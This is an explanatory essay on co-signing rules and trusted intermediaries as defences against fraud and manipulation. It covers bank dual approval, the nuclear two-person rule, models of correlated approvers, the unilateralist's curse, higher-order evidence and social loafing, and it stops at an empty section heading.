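# Co-signing rules and trusted intermediaries as a defence against manipulation

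## What co-signing rules and trusted intermediaries are

A co-signing rule requires two or more people to approve an action before it takes effect. Companies, hospitals and armed forces use such rules for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Depending on the field, the rule may be called dual authorisation, the four-eyes principle or the two-person rule. A trusted intermediary is a third party, such as an adviser, bank, trustee or relative, who stands between a person and a risky action to protect that person. Both arrangements exist because someone acting alone can make a mistake, be deceived or steal, and nobody else may notice until the damage is done.

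In a hypothetical case, a fraudster sends a clerk in a company's finance department an email that appears to come from the chief executive. The fraudster falsely claims that the company is about to buy a competitor and that a deposit of €500,000 has to reach the seller's account today. He instructs the clerk to tell nobody, because a leak would wreck the purchase.

The clerk is the decision-maker, the person whose decision it is and whom a manipulator approaches first. The fraudster is the manipulator, an outsider who uses deception or pressure to win approval for something that people who knew the true facts would refuse. If the clerk can send the money alone, the fraud succeeds as soon as the clerk believes the email. If the company also requires the head of accounts to approve any payment this large, both are approvers, because the payment needs the consent of each. The head of accounts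 is the second approver, the one the rule adds. The fraudster's demand for secrecy now hinders the fraud, because the clerk has to tell the head of accounts about the payment in order to send it.

### Forms of the rule

Dual approval is an everyday co-signing rule that banks offer as a service to business customers. Elif Kayhan, a fraud-risk executive at Citi, describes the bank's version in *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024). A "maker" creates the payment request, and the bank's system sends it to a pool of "checkers" whom the company has chosen beforehand. One of them verifies the request on a separate device and releases the money. The company decides which types and sizes of payment need a checker. Kayhan recommends naming at least three possible approvers for each, so that holidays and illness do not stop the business.

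The protection depends on these settings. If the company sets its threshold at €1 million, the clerk's payment never reaches a checker. Letting any one of three checkers approve a payment keeps payments moving, but the fraudster then needs to persuade only the most trusting of the three.

Cryptocurrency owners use a more general form, the multi-signature wallet. The wallet has *n* keys, usually held by different people, and the funds move only when *m* of them have signed. In a two-of-three wallet, a thief who steals one key cannot move the funds, and an owner who loses one key can still pay. In general, a thief needs *m* keys, while *n* − *m* + 1 missing or unwilling key-holders are enough to freeze the funds, so raising *m* makes theft harder but freezing easier. The clerk and the head of accounts are a two-of-two arrangement, in which either can stop a payment, and so are the two officers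 who verify an order to launch a nuclear missile.

Two signatures alone do not make a co-signing rule worth having, and the standard definitions include further requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. In the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, the *Four Eyes Principle* requires the reviewer to be "independent and competent". Independence is the degree to which one approver's errors are unrelated to the other's, and separate desks and passwords are not enough to ensure it. If the head of accounts looks only at the same forged email as the clerk, they will tend to be wrong together.

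Co-signing differs from separation of duties, which splits a task so that no one person controls all of it. *Segregation of duties*, guidance from the Australian government's Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, gives typical examples: whoever creates a supplier's record should not also process that supplier's invoices, and whoever orders equipment should not also confirm that it arrived. A co-signing rule has two people judge the same action, whereas separation of duties has them perform different parts of it, and it may be nobody's job to judge the whole. If the clerk's company had relied on separation alone, a colleague would have entered the new account in the supplier list and the clerk would then have paid it. The colleague could have done that part correctly without asking why the company owed half a million euros. Citi's system combines the two, since the maker and the checker must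 be different people and the checker sees the complete payment.

### Trusted intermediaries and their powers

A co-signing rule mostly protects an organisation, or the public, from what one of the organisation's members might do. A trusted intermediary protects the person who is acting, often someone who is spending their own money and has every right to. How much power the intermediary should have is therefore a more delicate question. The intermediary could be allowed to advise the person, to delay the action or to forbid it.

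The company's bank could play this role in the clerk's case. If the bank can only advise, someone there rings the clerk and points out that the receiving account is new and that demands for secrecy are a common sign of fraud, but the clerk can still send the money. If the bank can delay, it puts a hold on the transfer, a temporary block while someone investigates, which works against a fraudster who insists on payment today. If the bank can forbid, it can refuse the payment even if the clerk still wants to make it. The bank is then in effect a second approver, although the company may never have asked for one. The law varies between settings on which of these powers it allows and who can hold them.

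Anyone who can stop another person's transactions can abuse that power. The usual legal safeguard is a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally in another person's interest rather than one's own. A trustee owes this duty to the beneficiaries of the trust, but a bank that only carries out a customer's payments ordinarily doesn't owe it to the customer.

### Three dangers

People want a second person to check a decision for different reasons. The decision-maker may make an honest mistake, be deceived or pressured by an outsider, or be dishonest.

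Published guidance does not give these equal weight. The Open Risk Manual names poor execution of routine work and fraud by the firm's own people as the main targets of the four-eyes principle, and does not list deception by outsiders. NIST's security control on dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, concerns insider threats. It suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, in which people meant to check one another secretly agree to cooperate against those they serve. Kayhan, writing for businesses that receive fraudulent emails every week, puts payment scams first, followed by stolen passwords, processing errors and internal fraud. Pressure gets less attention than deception, though the Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre tells agencies to confirm that nobody can override the separation of duties under pressure or coercion. Much of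 this advice therefore concerns mistakes and fraud by staff, and a firm that follows it to stop impostors is relying on a measure designed largely for other purposes.

This matters because a rule that works against one danger can be useless against another. If the head of accounts checks each payment by comparing the account number on the screen with the number in the request, she has a good way to catch a mistyped digit. But the check doesn't stop the forged email. The fraudster supplied the number and the clerk copied it correctly, so the two numbers match and the payment goes through.

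Co-signing also protects against stolen passwords. If a second person must approve a payment from a separate device, a criminal who logs in as the clerk cannot release it alone. The head of accounts may need little judgement to stop the fraud, because the clerk, if asked, will not know about the payment. Asking does not help when a forged email has deceived the clerk, who will sincerely confirm the payment.

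If the clerk is the thief, the company needs a second approver who is honest and stays honest, which is the reason for rotating the job. But rotation does not help two honest people spot a good forgery. A check such as phoning the chief executive on a number the company already holds would quickly expose the impostor. That check would fail if the real chief executive were stealing from the company, or if the clerk and the head of accounts had agreed to split the money and skipped the call. We therefore need to know which threat co-signing is meant to stop before we can judge whether it works.

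### Two ways of being wrong

Any check on an action can fail in two ways. A wrongful approval lets through an action that someone should have stopped, as when the €500,000 goes to the fraudster. A wrongful refusal stops an action that should have gone through. If the email had been genuine, for example, the head of accounts could have lost the company its deal to buy a competitor by blocking the deposit.

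Suppose the clerk behaves exactly as before once the company adopts the rule. Every payment still needs the clerk's approval, so every payment that goes through under the rule would also have gone through without it. The second approver can only block payments the clerk has approved, so wrongful approvals can't rise and wrongful refusals can't fall. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many bad payments the second approver blocks for each good one, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

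A clerk who knows that someone else will also check a payment may check it less carefully, and may then approve payments that a clerk working alone would have queried. If this happens often enough, co-signing can even increase wrongful approvals.

### The nuclear two-person rule

Some of the most elaborate co-signing rules govern nuclear weapons, and the US government has published a lot about them. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND Corporation memorandum, proposed locks on the weapons and sensors to keep a warhead from firing without authorisation. Two years later, officials developed standards for nuclear "surety", the government's word for safety, security and control combined. Those standards did not change in substance until December 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program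 Standards*.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have worked at Delta One, an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles in South Dakota. When a coded message arrives, the two officers on duty check that it is authentic, unlock a safe and take a launch key each. The commander reads out the codes, the deputy verifies and repeats them, and they turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. The launch also requires a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post, so an officer who forced a colleague to turn a key would still need the agreement of people out of reach.

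The rule also applied on ordinary days. A yellow line on the floor at Delta One marked the start of a "no-lone zone". According to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*, anyone who crossed it had to be with, or at least in sight of, another person who could detect erratic behaviour or sabotage.

The Air Force chooses who may serve on a two-person team far more carefully than most companies choose a second approver. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), each team member must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the task's safety requirements, have completed training and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, nor may the guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone team up with someone inside it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon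 Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars from these teams anyone with access to a category of secret information that includes ways to bypass a weapon's safeguards.

The official claims for the rule have become more modest over time. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorised act. By 2020 the Department of the Air Force had changed this aim to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The department also permits deviations, for instance when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon's security.

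The biggest limit of the two-person rule is that it applies to carrying out a launch order but not to the decision to give one. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, the President needs nobody's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Senior officers join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure that the President is fully informed, which makes them trusted intermediaries with the power to advise. The President can decide alone because there is so little time. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten of those minutes to decide.

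The officers at the consoles therefore check that an order is genuine, but their procedure includes no step for checking whether the President had good grounds for it. If a false warning of attack or a lie persuaded a President to order a launch, the order would be authentic and the officers would be right to verify it. The clerk's company would have the same gap if the head of accounts checked only that the payment request came from the clerk.

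Nuclear planners worry about both kinds of failure. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* chapter states that a weapon must always detonate when the President authorises it and never otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) likewise requires protection against "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use", which closely resemble wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, calls the tension between these requirements the always/never dilemma and describes the two-person rule as a common way of managing it. It points out that a state that cares most about "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use.

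### Four views

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how much a second approver helps. Supporters of co-signing argue that a manipulator who has deceived one person must then deceive another, and will often fail. Sceptics think the second check is often not a real one, because the approver trusts the colleague who has already signed. Economists who study collusion see the co-signer as another person someone can corrupt. Other critics point to delay, wrongful refusals and hold-up, in which an approver withholds consent to extract something in return.

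## The case for co-signing: a manipulator must deceive two people

One of the best-known early arguments for requiring a second consent concerns legislatures rather than payments.

### Madison's second chamber

*The Federalist 62* (1788), generally attributed to James Madison, defended the proposed United States Senate as a check on the House of Representatives. A bill would need the consent of both chambers, which Madison thought "doubles the security to the people".

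Madison's reasons cover dishonesty, manipulation and honest mistakes. He argued that anyone plotting to seize power or betray the public would have to corrupt two bodies instead of one. Large single assemblies also give in to sudden passions, and "factious leaders" seduce them into bad resolutions. Most legislators come from private life, serve briefly and never study the law closely, so they make mistakes. Madison blamed the bad laws of his day mostly on ignorance rather than bad intentions.

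Madison also saw that a second chamber adds little if it resembles the first, because similar bodies are more likely to conspire. He therefore wanted the two to differ in every way compatible with working together. State legislatures would choose senators, who had to be at least 30 years old, compared with 25 for representatives. He also argued that a body meant to correct the first chamber's susceptibility to demagogues must not share it, so it should be smaller and its members should serve long terms.

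Madison conceded that such a complicated check on legislation might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial". He accepted that risk because he thought American governments made too many laws, too easily. Someone who thought that good laws failed more often than bad ones passed could follow all of his reasoning and still oppose the Senate.

Modern internal control, the procedures by which an organisation guards against its own errors and frauds, follows the same thinking. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the standards for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The 2025 revision added material on fraud and improper payments, and GAO lists segregation of duties among the controls that managers should design. GAO (2025) emphasised preventive controls when it announced the revision. Co-signing is a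 preventive control because a second approver can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, whereas an audit finds it afterwards.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose a manipulator has probability *p* of fooling each of two approvers. If their errors are independent, he fools both with probability *p*², so a one-in-ten chance becomes one in a hundred.

Errors are rarely quite unrelated. The correlation ρ measures how closely they go together, from 0 for full independence to 1 for two approvers who are always wrong together. To bring ρ into the calculation, let *X* equal 1 if the manipulator fools the first approver and 0 if he doesn't, and let *Y* do the same for the second. The probability that he fools both is the average value of *XY*. That average equals the product of the two separate averages, *p*², plus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. The covariance is ρ times the two standard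 deviations, and each standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore:

probability of fooling both = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, the chance of fooling both approvers is 1% at ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1, where the second approver adds nothing. Dividing this chance by *p* gives the chance of fooling the second approver once the first has been fooled, which is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). At ρ = 0.5 this is 55%, so the second approver catches 45% of the frauds that get past the first. In practice, ρ depends largely on whether the two approvers judge from separate evidence.

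The difference grows when the manipulator can keep trying. If he makes ten unrelated attempts and nobody learns from the failures, he has a 65% chance of getting at least one past a single approver. His chance is just under 10% against two independent approvers, and 43% against two whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5. To regain a 10% chance on a single attempt against two independent approvers, he would need a lie that fools each of them 32% of the time.

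Requiring a second approver also makes it more likely that a sound request will be refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, and their errors are independent, both approve only 90.25% of them (0.95 × 0.95), so the rate of wrongful refusal rises from 5% to 9.75%.

Suppose a company receives 10 fraudulent payment requests for every 10,000 sound ones and loses €500,000 each time a fraud succeeds. One approver lets through an average of one fraud and blocks 500 sound payments. Two independent approvers let through an average of 0.1 frauds and block 975 sound payments. The second approver therefore saves €450,000 but blocks another 475 sound payments, so the rule saves money overall if a blocked payment costs the company less than about €950. The company should adopt the rule if a refusal usually means a phone call and a day's delay, but not if refusals often lose it a major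 deal.

Correlation between the approvers' errors leaves the break-even figure at €950 if ρ is the same for frauds approved and sound requests refused. Let *q* be the chance that an approver wrongly refuses a sound request. Adding the second approver stops a further (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*) of the frauds and a further (1 − ρ)*q*(1 − *q*) of the sound requests, so a shared ρ reduces the benefit and the cost in proportion. A second approver who always makes the same decision as the first adds a salary and no benefit, but blocks no additional sound requests. Co-signing does worse when the two approvers fall for the same forgeries but reject honest requests for different reasons. With ρ at 0.5 for frauds and 0 for refusals, the break-even figure drops to about €470.

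### When all must approve and when any one may

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways to combine fallible judgements. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it, as under a co-signing rule that requires everyone's consent. In a polyarchy, several people or firms can each approve projects on their own, so one may approve a project that another has rejected. Sah and Stiglitz start from the idea that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and that an organisation's structure determines how those errors add up.

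The table shows the contrast using the error rates from the example above. It assumes that approvers err independently and adds a two-of-three rule for comparison.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |

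A hierarchy does better where bad proposals are common or ruinous, and a polyarchy does better where good proposals are common and rejecting one is a serious loss. Publishing works well as a polyarchy because an eleventh publisher can still print a good novel that ten have turned down, and a bad novel does little harm. Large bank transfers suit a hierarchy because the harm from one bad approval can exceed the benefit of hundreds of prompt payments.

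Let *B* be the total harm the bad requests would do and *G* the total benefit of the sound ones. Requiring both signatures beats accepting either one exactly when *B* × *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *G* × *q*(1 − *q*). Requiring both also beats a single approver under the same condition, because moving from a single approver to "both must approve" changes the result by exactly as much as moving to "either may approve", in the opposite direction. So if we ignore the second person's time, one of the two-person rules always does at least as well as a single approver.

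The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 1/2 and small when *p* is close to 0 or 1. A second approver therefore helps most against a fraud that fools about half the people who see it, and adds little against one that fools almost nobody or almost everybody. For example, a forgery that fools nine people in ten fools two independent approvers 81% of the time.

The two-of-three rule has lower error rates than a single approver in both columns. This is the appeal of committees. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) trace it to a reluctance to leave important questions to one fallible person, though they also take into account the hours committees consume. In principle, more people could make errors rarer still. Sah (1991) mentions an engineering theorem by Moore and Shannon that enough unreliable components can form a completely reliable system. But the theorem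 requires infinitely many components, which Sah points out an economist would call an infinite cost.

All of these figures generously assume that people judge as carefully in a group as they would alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many organisations are unintentionally polyarchies. If any of four clerks can send a payment alone, a fraudster can write to all four. If he has a 10% chance of fooling each clerk, he has a 34% chance of fooling at least one. If the company requires any two of the four to approve, his chance of success falls to about 5%.

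*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that the same problem arises without a fraudster. In one of its examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows.

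In their model, several people consider an action that any of them could take. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person acts only if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased and their average estimate is quite accurate, because whether anyone acts depends only on the most optimistic estimate.

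If all four had to agree, they would take the harmful action less than once in a thousand times. But giving everyone a veto creates the reverse of the curse, because one person's mistake can block a good action. Suppose the true value is +1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action harmful, so with four vetoes there is a 50% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve a national interest, but others may come from the member whose honest estimate is the most pessimistic.

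In the model, adding a second approver cuts wrongful action from 16% to 2.5% when the true value is −1, but raises wrongful refusal from 16% to 29% when it is +1. Both changes are about 13 percentage points, so co-signing gains nothing if good and bad proposals are equally common and equally important. It helps only when there is more to fear from bad actions than from missed good ones, as Madison believed was the case in lawmaking.

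A veto also helps outsiders who want to prevent something. A competitor who wants to block a purchase needs to frighten only one of the two approvers. If he has an independent 10% chance of frightening each, his chance of blocking the purchase rises from 10% with one approver to 19% with two.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies that avoid both curses, including a majority vote. With five people and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly acts about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any of the five can act alone. A majority wrongly blocks a +1 action equally rarely. Where people cannot confer, each can consider what it would mean if her opinion were decisive. If she can act alone, it would mean she is the most optimistic person in the group, which should make her more cautious. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54,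 and each person in a group of four only on an estimate above 1.

Someone who holds a veto should make the opposite adjustment. Her refusal matters only if everyone else has said yes, and their agreement is evidence in favour. This is good advice among honest colleagues, but it is risky when a manipulator is involved. The head of accounts would treat the clerk's signature as a reason to sign, which would help a fraudster who had already fooled the clerk.

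Bostrom and colleagues themselves also raise a historical objection. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most officials with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that the historical record favours unilateral action.

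Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Neither answer shows that a general rule of conformity would do more good than harm. But the objection is much weaker against co-signing for particular actions. A company can require two signatures on transfers to new accounts and still let its staff publish, invent and complain without permission.

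### Why confidence cannot certify itself

A voluntary system, in which the clerk consults a colleague whenever a payment seems doubtful, can fail against a successful manipulator. A clerk who believes a forged email can feel as sure as one who has received a genuine instruction, and so never asks for help.

Philosophers study this problem under the name "higher-order evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes it as evidence about how well someone is reasoning, or is placed to reason, rather than about the question they are trying to answer. The standard example comes from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008). A pilot does tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia impairs judgement, but the pilot's reasoning can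 still feel perfectly sound to her. Elga argues that she should become much less confident, even if she has made no mistake.

The altitude is evidence about how reliable her calculation is, though not about how much fuel she has. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Rechecking the figures and finding them convincing won't help her, because a hypoxic pilot would find them convincing too.

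A colleague on the ground with the same charts has no such reason for doubt. He is useful because whatever may be distorting the pilot's reasoning is not distorting his, so he need not be cleverer than she is or know more about the fuel. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) makes a similar point about opinions. If Alice and Ben have the same evidence and Alice reaches a conclusion first, her opinion gives Ben a check on his reasoning but gives her no check on her own.

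Christensen also imagines a drug that ruins most people's ability to solve logic puzzles but leaves them feeling normal. You watch videos of earlier subjects stating absurd answers with extreme confidence. You then solve a practice puzzle easily, and learn that the drug was in the coffee you just drank. Christensen thinks you should now be much less sure of your answer, however obvious it looks.

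A manipulator can do to a target what the drug does to these subjects. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into something enough, so someone who can fake that feeling can get them to stop looking too early. Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

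The company's figures show when this conclusion holds. The clerk finds 95% of sound requests convincing and 10% of fraudulent ones. Out of 10,000 sound requests and 10 frauds, the clerk is convinced by 9,500 sound requests and 1 fraud, so the odds that a convincing request is fraudulent are about a tenth of the odds for all requests. If a forger's emails convince the clerk 95% of the time, being convinced doesn't change the odds. The clerk's confidence is therefore informative about ordinary requests and clumsy frauds, but not about frauds by the most skilled manipulators.

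The experimental evidence supports this qualified version of the claim better than the absolute one. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 samples of people judging whether others were lying and found a correlation of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. More confident judges also tended to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true. But *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* points out that such correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether a given person is more accurate when they feel confident. It found that high-confidence decisions about lying were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

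People can also fail to notice real hypoxia. In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026) had 23 people, most of them active pilots, breathe air with as little oxygen as at about 20,000 feet. Only 56.5% reported noticing that they were hypoxic, and 21.7% had reported it earlier while breathing normal air, so their sensations were only a weak guide to their condition. They did about as well as usual on two mental tests, though practice may have helped, since everyone took the low-oxygen session second. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they were reasoning badly without knowing it. A review of military research, *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, is closer to the philosophers' example. It reports that hypoxia weakens people's ability to notice their own impairment and can bring on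 euphoria and a strong sense of wellbeing.

### The cost of deferring

Suppose the altitude did not affect the pilot and she calculated correctly. Her gauges and maps still show that she has enough fuel. If she turns back, she abandons a correct, well-supported conclusion. Christensen admits that a perfect reasoner who lowers her confidence in this way is worse off in one respect, because she no longer believes what her evidence best supports. A clerk who has properly checked a genuine request is in the same position when the head of accounts refuses it.

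Some philosophers conclude that the pilot should not defer. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls steadfast views, she should dismiss the warning and keep trusting her calculation. Others would have her stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence, which is an odd basis for deciding to fly across an ocean. The case against deferring is still a serious one, because warnings of impairment can be expected to lead someone who always reasons perfectly away from the truth.

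The usual reply is that the pilot cannot tell whether she has reasoned perfectly. She might argue that her calculation was correct and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia, but an impaired pilot could argue the same with equal conviction. Miriam Schoenfield, whose work the encyclopedia describes, distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to make is to leave at 10:00, even though leaving at 10:30 would be the best plan to follow. Trusting your reasoning when it is sound would likewise be an excellent plan if you could follow it, but a person who can't tell sound reasoning from impaired reasoning needs a different one.

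Even some opponents of deferring accept part of this. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that the pilot's evidence still supports believing there is enough fuel. But she would criticise a pilot who sticks to that belief for showing a bad disposition, because habitually ignoring such warnings will usually end badly.

Co-signing also requires less of the clerk than these arguments about belief suggest, because it restricts only what the clerk can do. The clerk can still believe that the payment is sound. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same division in their own setting with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule cannot make an exception for clerks who feel certain, because every clerk whom a fraudster had fully convinced would qualify. It would then stop only the frauds that the clerk already doubted.

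This leaves open how often the rule should apply. The pilot's altitude gives her a specific reason to distrust herself. Elga does not think that the mere possibility of error calls for the same caution, and it would be hard to act on anything if it did. So a company needs some equivalent of the altimeter, a warning that the clerk can recognise without first deciding whether the request is honest. Examples include a new account number, an unusually large sum, and an instruction to tell nobody.

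## The sceptics' case: the second check is often not a real check

The arithmetic in favour of a second approver assumed that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. Sceptics think instead that each approver relies on the other, so a payment can carry two signatures even though nobody has examined it properly.

### Landau and Sagan on redundancy

Engineers call a part redundant if another part can do the same job when it fails. The political scientist Martin Landau thought governments should value redundancy as much as engineers do. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), he argued against reformers who treated every overlap between public agencies as waste. His argument, like the case for two independent approvers, relies on multiplying small probabilities of failure. He saw redundancy in the US Constitution, with its separate branches,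 states and two legislative chambers.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) is the best-known warning against this reasoning. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, a single failure that defeats the whole system. Each added guard might be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which guards leave the work to one another. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. For example, a company that has just added a second approver might let its clerk pay larger sums to newer suppliers.

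Landau's spare parts, such as a car's second brake circuit, work the same whether or not there is a backup, but a guard or a clerk knows about the backup and may shirk or overcompensate because of it.

How much this matters depends on how much people shirk. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustrative numbers, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, the whole force is useless. But if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and never collapses. If the multiplier is 0.95, its effectiveness gets close to 100%. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which of these assumptions was right.

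Even on Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps. Each guard is only 60% effective, but an attacker has to get past both, so together they are 84% effective. Two guards would do worse than one only if each dropped below 50%, which means losing a third of the effectiveness they had alone.

Adding guards can also make each guard perform better. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. A very small force may also have too few people to operate a two-person rule. However, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism can do harm, but measuring that harm in a real organisation requires observation.

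### Diffusion of responsibility

People feel less responsible for an outcome when others share responsibility for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The resulting drop in effort is called social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research showing that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others. They loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A co-signing rule can easily meet all three conditions.

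*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 15% agreed that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said this of some colleagues. Nearly half thought that a double check shares out the responsibility, and 28% described the checks in everyday practice as a superficial routine. Yet 94% were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their own unit did it.

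### A model of effort

Loafing doesn't require laziness or bad faith. It can follow from a sensible calculation about where effort does any good.

Suppose a checker can choose how carefully to look. Let *e* be the probability that she detects an error. Care takes time and attention, which we value at *ke*²/2, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. She bears a loss *L* if the error gets through. Let *a* = *L*/*k*, the ratio of her potential loss to the burden of checking, and assume that *a* is less than 1.

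If she works alone, her expected cost is *L*(1 − *e*) + *ke*²/2. A small increase in *e* saves her *L* per unit and costs her *ke* per unit, so she stops at *e* = *L*/*k* = *a* and misses a share 1 − *a* of the errors.

When there is a second checker and neither can see how carefully the other is looking, the first checker's care makes a difference only if the second misses the error, which happens with probability 1 − *e*₂. The benefit of her care shrinks to *L*(1 − *e*₂), so she chooses *e*₁ = *a*(1 − *e*₂). The second checker reasons the same way. Their choices are best responses to each other only when both choose *e* = *a*/(1 + *a*). Each then misses 1/(1 + *a*) of the errors, and 1/(1 + *a*)² get past both.

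With *a* = 0.5, a lone checker misses 50% of errors and a pair misses 44%, so hiring a second person reduces the miss rate by six percentage points. With *a* = 0.8, a lone checker misses 20% and a pair misses 31%. The two arrangements perform equally when *a*² + *a* = 1, at about *a* = 0.62, and above that two checkers are worse than one. Adding a second checker does the most damage when the first was conscientious, because a conscientious checker has the most care to lose.

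These results depend on who bears the loss from a mistake. In the model, each checker bears the full loss whenever an error gets past both. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors missed at *a* = 0.5 | Errors missed at *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50% | 20% |
| Two, each bearing the full loss if both miss | 44% | 31% |
| Two, splitting that loss equally | 64% | 51% |
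| Two, each bearing the full loss for any error she misses herself | 25% | 4% |

If the checkers split the blame, they miss more errors than a lone checker at every value of *a*. If each answers for her own misses, even those her colleague catches, she has no reason to relax, and the second check works as Landau would expect. So a company that wants two real checks should record what each approver missed, not only the errors that got past both.

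The model also assumes that the checkers are equally able, that their misses are unrelated once they have chosen how hard to look, and that professional pride doesn't motivate them. It ignores wrongful refusals. The loss *L* has to take account of how rare errors are. A clerk who sees one fraud in a thousand payments expects to gain little from any single check. That makes *a* small, so a second checker helps slightly but neither checks with much care. If the second checker can see exactly how hard the first has looked, and *a* is 0.5 or more, the first does best by not looking at all. The second then does the job alone, and the miss rate returns to 1 − *a*.

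In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) proved a more general version, in which each checker becomes less careful as the team grows. Another checker makes the team more reliable only if cutting one's own miss rate by 1% raises the marginal cost of care by more than 1%. When that cost rises steeply, easing off slightly saves a lot of effort, so checkers don't ease off much further. In the model above with *a* = 0.8, a team would need eight checkers to miss fewer errors than one checker working alone.

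### Loafing in the laboratory

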